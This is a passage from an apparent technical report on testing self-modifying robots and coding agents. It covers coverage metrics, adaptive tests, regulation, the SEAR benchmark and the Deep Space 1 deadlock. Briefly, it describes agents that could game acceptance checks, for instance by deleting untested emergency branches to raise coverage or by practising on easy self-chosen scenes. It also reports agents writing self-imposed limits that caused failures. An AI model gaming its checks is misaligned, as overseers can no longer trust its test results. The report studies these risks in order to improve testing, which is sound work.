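That assumption is about the process, which developers can test directly. The swarm experiment did this on a small scale, since every run used a newly written program. Its 85% success rate is therefore relevant to the next program the swarm requests, even though that program is untested.

A good record can reduce the number of trials that each new version needs. Suppose one accepted change in 20 introduces a fault that makes 2% of runs fail, and the other changes introduce no failures. A new version then has a 5% chance of containing such a fault before anyone tests it. After 100 clean trials, the chance is

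(0.05 × 0.98^100) / (0.05 × 0.98^100 + 0.95) ≈ 0.7%

Without the record, the same 100 trials would leave a failure rate of 2% entirely plausible.

Building the record takes many trials, however. To show with 95% confidence that at most one change in 20 introduces a fault, developers need 59 consecutive changes without one. They also have to test each change thoroughly enough to notice a fault, and detecting a 2% failure rate with 95% probability takes about 150 trials. The whole record therefore needs nearly 9,000 trials, and it doesn't cover faults too rare for 150 trials to reveal.

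The record of past changes also applies only while the process that produces them stays the same. In Wang's experiment, for example, the language model changed partway through, so the early rounds are weak evidence about the later ones. Even with a fixed model, the agent may run out of easy repairs and turn to riskier ones. The record is most convincing when recent changes resemble the next one in size, purpose and the part of the code they affect.

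### Tests that change with the system

Regression tests check old abilities, but a changing system may also acquire new abilities and new ways to fail. *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* (Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues, 2018) proposes developing the test suite alongside the system, an approach it calls scenario coevolution. Each scenario records a situation, the system's behaviour in it, whether the system met its goal and how well it scored. Scenarios the system has mastered stay in the suite so that developers can notice if a later version loses the ability. A search also looks for situations that the system handles badly. After developers or a learning algorithm improve the system on those, the search has to find harder ones.

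Gabor and colleagues would also let a system change a great deal in the laboratory, less during installation and least during use. If it needs to change drastically during use, a human supervisor should usually get involved. For the final test, they recommend scenarios that overlap as little as possible with those used in development, because a system can adapt to its test suite as well as to its task. They acknowledge that independent scenarios are usually scarce.

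The paper sets out a framework and reports no experiment, so it offers no evidence that coevolution finds more faults than a fixed suite. Its definition of a self-adaptive system also requires every version to meet all the goals that earlier versions met, which is the "never worse" assumption from pooling, and a real system may violate it. If the suite keeps getting harder, a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80% may be due to a worse robot or to harder tests. Developers can tell the difference by keeping one part of the suite fixed. They also need a representative sample of ordinary situations to estimate the failure rate in use, because the rate on deliberately difficult situations doesn't measure it.

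Some researchers go further and run tests while the system is working. Fredericks and Cheng, in *Automated Generation of Adaptive Test Plans for Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe Proteus, a framework that adjusts its tests as conditions change. Their example is a network of servers that store copies of the same data. If damage to a disk reduces a server's capacity, a test that expects the original capacity will fail even though the network still does its job. Proteus calculates how well each test fits the current conditions:

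relevance = 1 − |measured − expected| / |expected + variance|

An engineer chooses the variance to keep the result between 0 and 1. If the variance is zero and a server has 70 gigabytes when it should have 100, the relevance is 0.7. The test fails because Fredericks and Cheng set the pass mark at 0.75.

Proteus then compares the test result with a separate score for the requirement behind the test. If the test fails but the system still satisfies the requirement, Proteus searches for a more suitable expected value. If the test passes but the system violates the requirement, the system has to reconfigure itself and the test needs adjusting. If the test fails and the system violates the requirement, the system reconfigures itself and the test stays as it is. Tests of safety and other permanent requirements run every time, and Proteus is not allowed to alter them. They made up 7 of the 36 tests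 in the experiment.

Fredericks and Cheng ran 50 simulations of networks with 15 to 30 servers, in which links failed and messages went missing. Compared with a fixed test plan, Proteus ran significantly fewer irrelevant tests and produced fewer conflicts between tests and requirements. Testing during operation increased the average running time from 13.9 to 23.0 seconds but did not significantly change memory use. That delay might be too long for a robot that has to react within milliseconds.

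The experiment measured whether the tests stayed relevant, not whether they found more faults. Proteus also relies on the requirement scores being correct. If a score misses a fault, Proteus may adjust the test until the test accepts the faulty behaviour. This is a good reason to keep safety tests fixed, as *An Empirical Analysis of the Mutation Operator for Run-Time Adaptive Testing* (Fredericks, 2018) also did in simulations of a robot vacuum cleaner. A more important limitation for self-modifying code is that engineers prepare a test plan in advance for each configuration Proteus may encounter, but nobody can list all the programs a coding agent might write.

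Requirements can also change during operation. A verification group at the University of Bristol, led by Kerstin Eder, argues that systems with evolving functions need flexible specifications, which makes it harder to test whether a system conforms to them. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (2023) addresses part of this problem with a method that alters a monitor as it runs and preserves its intermediate results. Suppose a robot must confirm its grasp within ten seconds of closing the gripper, and the limit drops to five seconds while a monitor is timing it. Restarting the monitor would lose the time at which the gripper closed. The researchers demonstrated the method over five successive changes of requirement.

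Eder, Huang and Peleska draw a stronger conclusion about vehicles that make and exchange plans as they travel. In their slides for a 2021 talk, *Complete Agent-driven Model-based Testing for Autonomous Systems*, they argue that approval before a vehicle enters service cannot settle its safety for good, so "re-validation and re-certification at runtime is required". This reasoning applies at least as strongly to a robot that rewrites its code. But the slides present runtime re-certification as a motivation and give no procedure for it, and the accompanying paper excludes behaviour that evolves over time from its scope. The paper's proposed online testing, in which software chooses each test step during execution, is for running large test campaigns, not for certifying a vehicle on the road.

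Any such procedure would have to specify what the robot does while the evidence for its new code is incomplete. Guidance from the University of York, *2.6 Handling change during operation*, treats monitoring a robot and defining its safe response to changes as separate tasks. For a self-modifying robot, the simplest safe response is often to keep running the last validated version until the new one has been validated, provided the old version is still safe in current conditions.

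### How current rules treat changing systems

Regulators have adopted versions of most of these replies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get changes approved in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for devices with AI software in December 2024.

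The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar exception. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, a change is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it in the original assessment.

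Coding agents do not fit well into either scheme. A manufacturer can specify which files the agent may edit and which tests an edit must pass, but it cannot describe edits the agent has not yet come up with. The FDA recommends that plans contain a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify and validate. This recommendation would suit an agent that adjusts a known setting within fixed limits much better than one that may write any new routine.

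UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, relies more on evidence about the process. Vehicle manufacturers must have a certified management system for software updates, and the certificate lasts at most three years. For each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects any characteristic covered by the vehicle's approval and, if it does, go back to the approval authority. The regulation depends on the manufacturer assessing each update before it reaches the vehicle, which would not happen if a car installed code it had just written for itself.

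Under the EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from 20 January 2027, manufacturers must set the limits of a machine's safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may modify settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. A control system with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. An independent body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Developers may avoid that assessment by keeping safety functions outside the editable code, though the wording leaves some doubt about how it applies to an agent that writes ordinary source code.

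For US weapon systems, the amount of retesting depends on what changed. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, Directive 3000.09 requires tests after every later change to confirm that critical safety features still work and to identify any new operating states, meaning new modes of behaviour. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order additional tests of each new or revised state, and a change to the rules for moving between states may require new operational tests of the whole system. The guidebook, which is advisory, recommends the same principles for autonomous systems that are not weapons.

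The guidebook describes test results for a system that modifies its own algorithm in use as only a "snapshot". It gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable, but testers would need to decide whether it was appropriate and how it affects the vehicle on other brown terrain. The guidebook also warns that a system that mostly meets common situations may lose its ability to handle rare but important ones. That loss would be slow to show up in records from normal operation, so the regression tests need to include those rare situations.

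## What coverage of code, requirements and environments measures

Coverage measures help testers notice when a test suite leaves out something important, such as a rare situation. The score depends on which items the testers list, such as the branches of a program or the kinds of junction a car may meet, so the same suite can score 100% on one list and 25% on another.

### Lines, branches and conditions

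This short function limits how fast a household robot carries things past people:

```
def carrying_speed(speed, person_near, rim_grasp, hot_load):
    if person_near and (rim_grasp or hot_load):
        speed = min(speed, 0.2)
    return speed
```

The robot slows to 0.2 metres per second if a person is near and it is either holding an object by the rim or carrying something hot.

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test has run. Here, a single test with a person nearby and a bowl held by the rim runs every line. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests have produced, so full branch coverage also requires a test in which the robot does not slow down. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter and requires, for each condition in a decision, two tests that differ only in that condition and produce different outcomes.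 For this function, four of the eight combinations of condition values are enough.

| Test | Person near | Rim grasp | Hot load | Limit applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether a person is near, tests 1 and 3 only in the grasp, and tests 3 and 4 only in the load.

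MC/DC catches some mistakes that branch coverage can miss. If a coding agent had written "and" instead of "or", a test with all three conditions true and another with all false would exercise both branches. The robot would behave correctly in both tests. MC/DC for the faulty line requires a test with a person near, a hot load and no rim grasp, and in that test the robot would fail to slow down.

But none of these criteria can detect missing code. If the agent had left out the check for hot loads, the program would hurry past a child while carrying a pan of boiling water. Yet the decision would have only two conditions, and the program would pass tests 1, 2 and 3, which would achieve full MC/DC.

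Existing code can also fail on values that no test has tried. A line that divides the distance to a person by their closing speed works whenever the person is approaching, and one test of that case covers the line completely, but the line crashes the program when the closing speed is zero.

Aviation guidance requires full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for software whose failure could prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, call the explicit rationale for trusting MC/DC in this role "extremely flimsy", but accept the requirement because it is only part of a broader safety effort. They cite studies that planted small faults in programs and exposed weaknesses in test suites that complied with an earlier edition of the guidance. They also warn against having a computer generate tests just to meet a coverage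 criterion, since such tests can run the required code without checking much of interest.

In a self-modifying system, an edit to the program can also change the list of items that coverage counts. Suppose a program has 40 branches and the tests exercise 36 of them, or 90%. If the agent adds a search routine with ten branches and the existing tests run four of them, coverage falls to 80%. If the agent instead deletes the four branches that no test exercises, coverage rises to 100%, but those branches may have been the robot's responses to rare emergencies. An acceptance rule that rewards higher coverage would reward their deletion, so testers need to check which branches an edit added or removed. A list of external situations avoids this problem because it can stay the same when the code changes, although testers have to rerun the tests on it.

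### Requirements

Requirements coverage is the share of written requirements that at least one test has checked. If the specification for the carrying function mentions hot loads, that requirement counts even if the agent wrote no code for it, so a suite with full requirements coverage would have exposed the missing condition.

Requirements coverage does not account for requirements that nobody wrote down. Alexander and colleagues imagine a courier robot that leaves the road to avoid a pile-up. Its developers had prepared it for ice but not for snow, and it treats the white ground ahead as grass. With its wheels locked, it slides towards a group of children with a sledge.

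The report also describes a detailed braking requirement that the robot must send a maximum-braking command to each wheel motor within 0.1 seconds of detecting a solid object two seconds ahead. The courier could satisfy that requirement even during the accident. Testing against a more general requirement, that the robot must not hit people, would reveal the problem, but only if the tests included snow. This is why Alexander and colleagues regard requirements-based testing as mainly verification rather than validation.

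Testers may also share the developers' blind spots. Alexander and colleagues suggest that analysts who list what a robot can encounter in the world are less likely to repeat the developers' assumptions than analysts who write tests directly. This is plausible, but they present no experiment comparing the two. The risk of shared blind spots is probably greater when one language model writes the code, the requirements and the tests.

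### Situations

Situation coverage is the share of a defined set of external situations in which testers have run the system. A situation is a starting state and the rules for how it develops. The same situation can play out in many ways, unlike a scripted sequence of events, because other cars, for example, may brake or turn in response to the robot.

Alexander and colleagues illustrate the idea with a self-driving car. If roads can leave a junction only to the north, east, south and west, there are 15 possible junction shapes, including dead ends. The car must also deal with four kinds of road user: cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians. A tester could require each shape and each road user to appear at least once, which gives 19 items to cover. Requiring every road user at every shape gives 60 combinations. If each test contains one junction and one road user, 15 tests can cover all 19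 items but at most 15 of the 60 combinations, or 25%.

Putting many situations into one box relies on what testers call a uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that the system fails in all of them or in none. That assumption can easily be wrong. For example, a lorry turning left from the north may swing wide while the test car turns right from the east, and a car that does not allow for the lorry's length may hit it. The box for a lorry at that junction does not specify directions, so a test with the lorry coming from the south would tick it without revealing the fault.

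Testers also have to decide when to count a situation, such as meeting a lorry at a crossroads, as covered. Checking the map before a run shows only that it contains a lorry and a crossroads, and the car may never meet the lorry there. Logging what happens during the run is more reliable, but it requires software that can recognise when such a meeting occurs.

### Simulated cars with planted faults

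*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) tested whether a suite with higher situation coverage finds more faults. The car had to reach a target on a simulated road network without hitting parked or moving cars, leaving the road or crossing the centre line without good reason. Three distances described each map: from the start to the target, from the last junction to the target, and from the target to the nearest obstacle. Each distance had six levels, giving 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells.

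A program generated random maps and ran a map only if its cell was still empty. After 20,000 candidate maps, it had filled about 170 cells, or 80%. The researchers gave a second generator the same computing time and ran every map it produced. It ran about 218 maps but filled only about 78 cells, or 36%. They repeated the comparison five times.

Hawkins and Alexander ran each map seven times, each time with a different fault in the car's software. Two faults misplaced the points the car steered towards. Three reduced its view of the road markings by removing half the scan, halving the resolution or halving the range. The last two affected overtaking. One stopped the car from turning towards its next steering point, and the other made it look for obstacles only straight ahead instead of where it was about to go.

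The coverage-guided and random methods both found all seven faults. Coverage-guided maps revealed an average of 5.05 faults each, compared with 4.50 for random maps, and 27% of them revealed all seven, compared with 20% of random maps. But the random method ran more maps in the same time, so it produced more fault-revealing runs in total, about 980 compared with 860.

The coverage-guided maps had their largest advantage on the two overtaking faults, revealing them in a share of runs 16 percentage points higher. These maps tended to have longer routes, which gave the car more opportunities to overtake, so the advantage may come from longer drives rather than a greater variety of situations.

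In a further experiment, Hawkins and Alexander compared map sets with coverage between about 38% and 68%. Differences in coverage accounted for only 17% of the variation in how often runs found a fault (r² = 0.17). However, the test was not sensitive, because the researchers had chosen seven of their 20 planted faults for being easy to trigger, and about a third of runs ended in an accident even with no planted fault. Some faults may therefore have been counted as found because of accidents unrelated to them.

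Later experiments in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, did not find an advantage for coverage-guided tests either. *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* (2023) followed up work by Tahir and Alexander in which random generation had revealed more failures. Proma and Alexander suspected that the planted faults had been too easy to find, so they made them milder. For example, one fault that had reduced the distance at which the car braked for another vehicle from 2.5 metres to 1 metre now reduced it to 1.5 metres. Random generation still did better overall. With the braking fault, the coverage-guided tests produced fewer failures than with no planted fault, so random variation was probably large.

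Proma and Alexander counted failures rather than distinct faults, which favours a suite that triggers the same easy failure many times. All three experiments used simple cars, few faults and short lists of situations. Their results give no reason to expect that a suite is better just because it has higher situation coverage, but they leave open whether coverage would help with a mature system whose remaining faults appear only in unusual circumstances. Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, have since applied the approach to the safety of a drone in a mine.

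### Combinations of factors

Testing every combination of factors becomes impractical as the number of factors grows. Tests of a household robot might vary eight factors: the object, the grasp, the load, the lighting, the floor, the clutter, the carrying speed and the people nearby. If each factor has five values, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. At five minutes per trial, one robot would have to run continuously for about 3.7 years to try each combination once.

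Combinatorial testing instead covers every combination of values within each small group of factors, such as a pair. Eight factors with five values each form 28 pairs of factors, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, which makes 700 in total. Each test sets a value for all eight factors, so it covers 28 of the 700 combinations, and at least 700 / 28 = 25 tests are necessary. With five values per factor, 25 tests are enough for up to six factors, so eight factors need somewhat more. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the smallest possible number of tests is generally unknown, but software can find test suites close to that size.

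Pairwise testing works well if most failures depend on only one or two factors. NIST reports this pattern in software from several fields, with progressively fewer failures requiring three or more factors. Study estimates of the share of faults that pairwise tests can find range from 50% to 97%. In one recalled medical device, an error occurred only when four settings or conditions coincided, including a particular number of elapsed days and a particular battery status.

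A robot may also fail only when three conditions occur together. A wet bowl, for example, might slip only if the robot holds it by the rim and moves fast. The eight factors have 7,000 possible triples of values, and each test covers 56 of them, so a suite of 40 tests covers at most 2,240, or about a third. Covering every triple takes at least 125 tests, and covering every group of four values takes at least 625. Three-way or four-way testing is therefore often practical in simulation but rarely on a physical robot. An option that needs fewer tests is to cover all pairs and add larger combinations only for factors that could cause serious harm together.

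Even a full set of pairs may not exercise every interaction. If the robot cannot find the bowl in the dark, a test with a dark room, a wet bowl and a high speed ends before the robot carries anything. The suite lists the pair "wet bowl, high speed" as covered, but the robot never carried a wet bowl at high speed in that test. Factor lists also tend to leave out timing and order, such as whether a person enters the room before or after the robot picks up the bowl.

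### From a percentage to a failure rate

NIST (2022) describes statistical and structural coverage metrics as "terribly inadequate" for many of the challenges of assuring autonomous systems, and is developing methods to measure how well tests cover the conditions a system may encounter. These methods still require someone to choose the factors and decide how finely to divide them. Hawkins and Alexander chose six levels per distance arbitrarily. Twelve levels would have produced 1,728 cells, and the 170 maps that achieved 80% coverage could have filled at most 10% of them.

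Coverage is also a weak measure of how reliable the robot is within each cell. After one successful trial, the tester can claim with 95% confidence only that the success rate in that cell is at least 5%. A program can therefore pass one trial in every cell and still fail often in many of them.

Calculating the failure rate in use also requires knowing how often each kind of situation occurs:

failure rate in use = Σ (share of use in cell i) × (failure rate in cell i)

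A robot might do 90% of its runs in ordinary conditions, 9% in poor light and 1% on wet floors, with failure rates of 0.1%, 2% and 30% respectively. Its overall failure rate in use would be 0.57%, and more than half of those failures would happen on wet floors, which account for only one run in 100. A test suite with equal numbers of trials in the three conditions would give a failure rate of about 10.7%. Both figures are correct, but only the 0.57% estimates the failure rate the user will experience.

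Estimates of how rare a situation is can be badly wrong, so Alexander and colleagues suggest leaving a wide margin when excluding situations as too rare to matter. For instance, if the target is a probability of one in a million, testers might exclude a situation only if its estimated probability is below one in 100 million.

### Ten successes in practice, ten new scenes

SEAR, the benchmark for self-improving robots, includes physical tests in which the system chooses its own practice situations. Wang and colleagues gave coding agents a two-armed robot and five tasks: putting a banana in a bowl, pushing a T-shaped block onto an outline, turning a cup upright, stacking blocks and spelling "SEAR" with letter cubes. The agent had up to 12 hours of practice per task and had to learn to reset the scene between attempts. Practice ended early after ten successes in a row, except in block stacking.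 The researchers then froze the program and ran it once on each of ten scenes that a human operator had set up.

Six practice runs reached ten successes in a row, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded on all ten new scenes. In the table, partial success counts as half a success.

| Agent and task | Successes in scored practice attempts | Score on the operator's ten scenes |
|---|---|---|
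| Fable 5.1: push the T-block | 26 of 29 | 100% |
| Opus 5: banana into bowl | 13 of 14 | 80% |
| Fable 5.1: banana into bowl | 10 of 10 | 70% |
| Fable 5.1: cup upright | 14 of 19 | 70% |
| Fable 5.1: spell SEAR | 11 of 18 | 40% |
| Opus 5: cup upright | 68 of 105 | 40% |

The six programs that reached the streak still did better on the test, averaging 67%, compared with 38% for the six that ran out of practice time on the same four tasks. Luck may explain part of the gap between practice and test. Opus 5 made 105 scored attempts at the cup task, enough for a mediocre program to succeed ten times in a row by chance. But luck is an unlikely explanation for Fable 5.1's spelling program, which reached its streak after 18 attempts. If its success rate in practice had been 40%, as it was on the test, the chance of a given ten attempts all succeeding would have been about 1 in 10,000.

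Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the starting states, because the agents' own resets rarely produced the hard cases that the operator set up. In Fable 5.1's spelling practice, the reset never left more than one block in the middle of the table or a required letter more than 0.48 metres from an arm. In the test, eight of the ten scenes had blocks in the middle, and two had a required letter more than half a metre away. The program's code for clearing the middle of the table ran in six test scenes but had never run in practice. Even a simple statement-coverage report would have shown before the test that this code had not been run.

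Opus 5's run on the T-block never reached ten successes in a row. Only 10 of its 64 practice starts required a turn of more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes. A program that succeeded in 20% of these hard starts and 95% of the easier ones would succeed about 83% of the time in practice and 50% of the time in the test. Nearly one in five sequences of ten practice starts would contain no hard start. A coverage list would not have revealed this problem, because practice did include large turns, though much less often than the test.

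Sometimes an accident made practice easier. In the third hour of its cup task, Opus 5 knocked a cup off the table. The next 169 attempts, including the ten successes in a row, used the two remaining cups.

Easy starting states also hid unnecessary limits in the programs. Fable 5.1 set a maximum reach of 0.49 metres with a vertical gripper, although tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended it to 0.56 metres. Its own resets never placed a letter beyond that limit, but the operator did in two scenes, and the program failed on both. All the scenes were physically possible, but in 87 of the 116 failed or partly successful outcomes that Wang and colleagues examined, the program had stopped because of a limit or rule that the agent had written itself. The count mixes whole scenes with single block placements, so the share is only a rough guide.

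GPT-6-astra varied its practice more deliberately. About 60% of its attempts were unscored experiments, many of them meant to change the next starting state, for example by turning the T-block 180 degrees or placing cups farther away. It never succeeded ten times in a row, and its frozen programs averaged 41% over the five tasks, compared with 36% for Opus 5 and 70% for Fable 5.1. Varied practice therefore did not guarantee a good program, but each agent had only one run, so the effect of the practice cannot be separated from that of the model.

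When GPT-6-astra controlled the robot live, looking at new images before deciding what to do, its average score rose to 88%. Fable 5.1 scored 66% live, slightly less than with its frozen programs. These live tests used only five scenes per task, and an episode typically took 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes for frozen code.

Wang and colleagues recommend setting up test scenes independently of the agent's resets. They also recommend against ending practice because of a streak on scenes the agent reset itself. Testers could also record the starting states during practice and compare how often each kind occurs with how often it is expected in use. This comparison would have exposed both the missing distant letters and the shortage of large turns.

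### Further from practice

In SEAR's simulated tests, performance falls as the situations differ more from those in practice. The table gives the average success rates of programs Opus 5 wrote and vision-language-action models it trained.

| Test situations | Program code | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| New starting states of practised tasks | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| Same tasks with changed scenes or hardware faults | 59.7% | 55.3% |
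| New tasks in the same simulator | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| New tasks in a new simulator | 28.7% | 10.2% |

The rows use different combinations of tasks, and the agent got its instructions late for the new tasks, so the table does not isolate the effect of distance. The overall decline is still large enough that the success rate on familiar tasks is a poor estimate of the rate on unfamiliar ones.

An average can also hide large differences within one category. Programs that Opus 5 developed on household tasks succeeded in 66% of trials under ten kinds of hardware fault. The success rate was only about 9% for the three faults that changed the fixed camera's position, angle or field of view, and about 90% for the other seven. The programs used a fixed estimate of the camera's position to turn pixels into locations on the table, and the code never checked whether the camera had moved. Trained models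 still had a 69% success rate when the camera moved. A single "hardware fault" category would therefore violate the uniformity hypothesis, and how it should be divided depends on how the system works.

Another SEAR experiment suggests that a list of places may be less useful than a list of abilities. Wang and colleagues froze one general-purpose program at four stages of its development and tested each version on the same 44 tasks, one per scene. Of 33 tasks tested both before and after the agent had explored the scene, 26 had the same result. Whether the program already had the routines for the task mattered more. In scenes the agent had never explored, the last version succeeded 52% of the time when it needed only routines that already worked elsewhere, and 1% when it needed one that had never worked, such as removing an object from a container. These figures come from one development run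 with one fixed layout per task, so they may not hold for other agents.

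## Unexpected events and how to test for them

A list of situations includes only those someone thought of, and a robot that runs for long enough will encounter others. How testers should prepare for an unexpected event depends on why it is unexpected.

Some events on the list are rare. If one run in 1,000 takes place on a wet floor, a household robot needs about 59,000 ordinary runs to encounter 59 wet floors. A tester can stage 59 by wetting the floor on purpose, which takes about five hours. If the robot handles all 59, its failure rate on wet floors is at most about 5%, with 95% confidence. Wet floors then cause a failure in at most about one in 20,000 ordinary runs, provided the staged floors resemble real ones and the estimate of one in 1,000 is right.

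Other events are on the list, but nobody has tested them together or in a particular order. A robot may cope with a wet floor and with a person entering the room, but not with a person who enters while its wheels are slipping. Combinatorial tests cover many such pairs, though they usually leave out timing.

The remaining events are not on any list. In one of SEAR's physical tests, Opus 5 was practising spelling with letter cubes when it knocked the S off the table, and no revision of its code could bring the letter back. Testers cannot stage events that nobody has imagined, but they can estimate how often new kinds of event occur and test the software against effects that many unknown causes share.

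### Deep Space 1

NASA launched the probe Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test new technologies, including the Remote Agent, software that ran the spacecraft from general goals instead of a detailed sequence of commands. A planner turned the goals into tasks, an executive carried out many tasks at once, and a diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft and suggested repairs. The Remote Agent did not modify its own code, but it had to choose its own actions in more situations than its developers could test.

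The Remote Agent's developers tested normal scenarios first, then variations. Fast but crude simulators revealed 100 to 200 bugs over 18 months, according to *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues). The most realistic testbeds were slow and in demand, so the team used them only for normal scenarios and some tests of performance and timing. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) explains that the team ran each test on the most available testbed whose result they could reasonably expect to hold on more realistic ones.

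The Remote Agent took control at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May 1999. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999) reports that it dealt with a simulated instrument failure, but that about 20 hours after the start it did not command the ion engine to shut down. Its executive had stopped issuing commands, although the rest of the software and the spacecraft were healthy.

The cause was a race condition, a fault that appears only when concurrent tasks happen to run in an unlucky order. Havelund and his colleagues had found the same pattern of error two years earlier in another part of the executive. That part contained a background task that checked the state of the spacecraft and slept when there was nothing to do. It could fail as follows:

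1. The background task finds everything in order.
2. It looks at a counter of new events, sees no change and decides to sleep.
3. Before it falls asleep, something changes on the spacecraft, which raises the counter and sends a wake-up signal.
4. The task goes to sleep anyway and misses the signal.

The fix is to put both the check and going to sleep inside one critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt. The code that failed in flight also lacked a critical section, and two tasks deadlocked, each waiting for an event that only the other could produce.

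This failure came from routine events occurring in a new order. Two tasks with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and ordinary tests mostly repeat the common ones. The fault did not appear in more than 300 hours of system-level tests on the ground. But by the 3/n rule, 300 hours without a failure only limit the failure rate to about 1% per hour, which allows up to an 18% chance of a failure within 20 hours. This estimate also assumes that conditions in flight matched those on the testbed, but Havelund and colleagues report that the testers had not anticipated the conditions that triggered the deadlock.

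A model checker avoids this dependence on luck by exploring every possible order of events in a simplified model of the program. In 1997, Havelund's team used a model checker called SPIN on part of the executive and found five errors, four of them caused by unexpected interleaving. Each check took at most 20 seconds, but writing the 500-line model of about 3,000 lines of code took 12 person-weeks. The team simplified the code informally and modelled only a few tasks, so SPIN could have missed other errors.

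That much manual work would be impractical for a robot that rewrites its code every night. The researchers therefore developed Java PathFinder, which automatically translates Java programs into SPIN's language. After the flight, a team picked out a suspicious piece of code by reading it, rewrote it in Java and used the tool to find the deadlock. The team had no contact with the engineers who were debugging the spacecraft. This shows that the tool could expose the fault once people had found roughly the right place, but it is weaker evidence that the tool could have searched the whole system.

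Within a day, the engineers traced the deadlock to an ordinary sequence of the software's own operations. They completed the remaining objectives with a six-hour scenario that Friday. They also wrote a patch, but the mission team decided not to install it because it had been tested too little and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur. In the other simulated failures, the Remote Agent correctly handled hardware faults its developers had prepared for. For example, SpaceDaily reports that the software switched to different thrusters when one appeared to be stuck off.

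### Estimating what remains unseen

Suppose a robot completes 500 runs in its normal surroundings, and its developers sort the unusual events in the logs into kinds, such as "door closed during delivery" or "object stuck to gripper". Twelve kinds occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next run will bring a kind of event not yet seen:

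chance of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n = 12 / 500 = 2.4%

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of runs.

To see why this works, let pᵢ be the chance that a run produces an event of kind i. The chance that this kind does not occur in the first n − 1 runs but occurs in run n is pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1). Summing this over all kinds gives the chance that run n produces a new kind. A kind seen exactly once is equally likely to have occurred in any of the n runs, so the expected number of such kinds is n times that sum. Dividing this number by n gives the chance of a new kind. If one run can produce several events, the formula gives the expected number of new kinds per run, which is at least as large as the chance of seeing any.

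The estimate is imprecise when the counts are small. If six more kinds occurred exactly twice, a rough 95% interval around the 2.4% would run from about 0.5% to 4.3%.

Marcel Böhme's *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018) applies this reasoning to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once, and Böhme treats program behaviours, such as the branches an input reaches, as species. If every input that triggers an undiscovered bug also reaches a new branch, the chance that the next input finds a new bug is at most the chance that it reaches a new branch.

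The estimate goes wrong when the source of the inputs changes. Many fuzzers save inputs that reached new code and generate variations on them, so their chance of finding a particular bug rises during the campaign. Böhme and colleagues later reported in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the usual estimators then substantially understate the remaining risk.

For a robot, the runs have to come from real operating conditions and be roughly independent. SEAR's agents set up their own practice scenes and rarely produced the hard ones, so an estimate from their practice logs could have been far too low. If a week of building work puts dust sheets on the floor in 30 runs, the event looks common even if it never happens again. The estimate also depends on how finely developers divide events into kinds, because treating every object stuck to the gripper as a separate kind would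 increase the number of kinds seen only once.

The program also has to stay the same. An edit can add new ways to fail and send the robot to places it has never visited. Counts of purely external events, such as power cuts, may still be valid after an edit, but developers have to start counting the robot's own failures again. The 2.4% is the chance of any new event, whether harmless or very dangerous.

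### Many rare events

Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that events too rare to matter individually may together cause most of the danger. In that case, developers cannot make a vehicle safe enough by driving it and fixing the cause of each failure as it occurs.

The argument depends on how the surprises are distributed. Imagine two homes in which a robot meets a surprise in about 1% of runs. In one home, the surprises come from ten kinds of event, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening per run. In the other, they come from 10,000 kinds, each with a 1 in a million chance. The robot repairs its code perfectly after each new kind of surprise, but each repair helps only with that kind.

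| | Ten kinds of event | 10,000 kinds of event |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an unrepaired surprise at the start | 1% | 1% |
| Expected repairs after 10,000 runs | 10 | about 100 |
| Chance of an unrepaired surprise after 10,000 runs | about 1 in 2 million | 0.99% |

In the home with 10,000 kinds of surprise, a hundred successful repairs barely lower the rate of surprises. Halving that rate would take about 693,000 runs, or 6.6 years at five minutes per run. Testers could detect this problem from the Good-Turing count, because after 10,000 runs about 99 kinds would have occurred exactly once, compared with none in the other home.

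Koopman's argument implies that if homes or roads have such a heavy tail, a self-modifying robot would need repairs that also work for events it has not yet encountered. The argument does not establish that they have one.

### Fault injection

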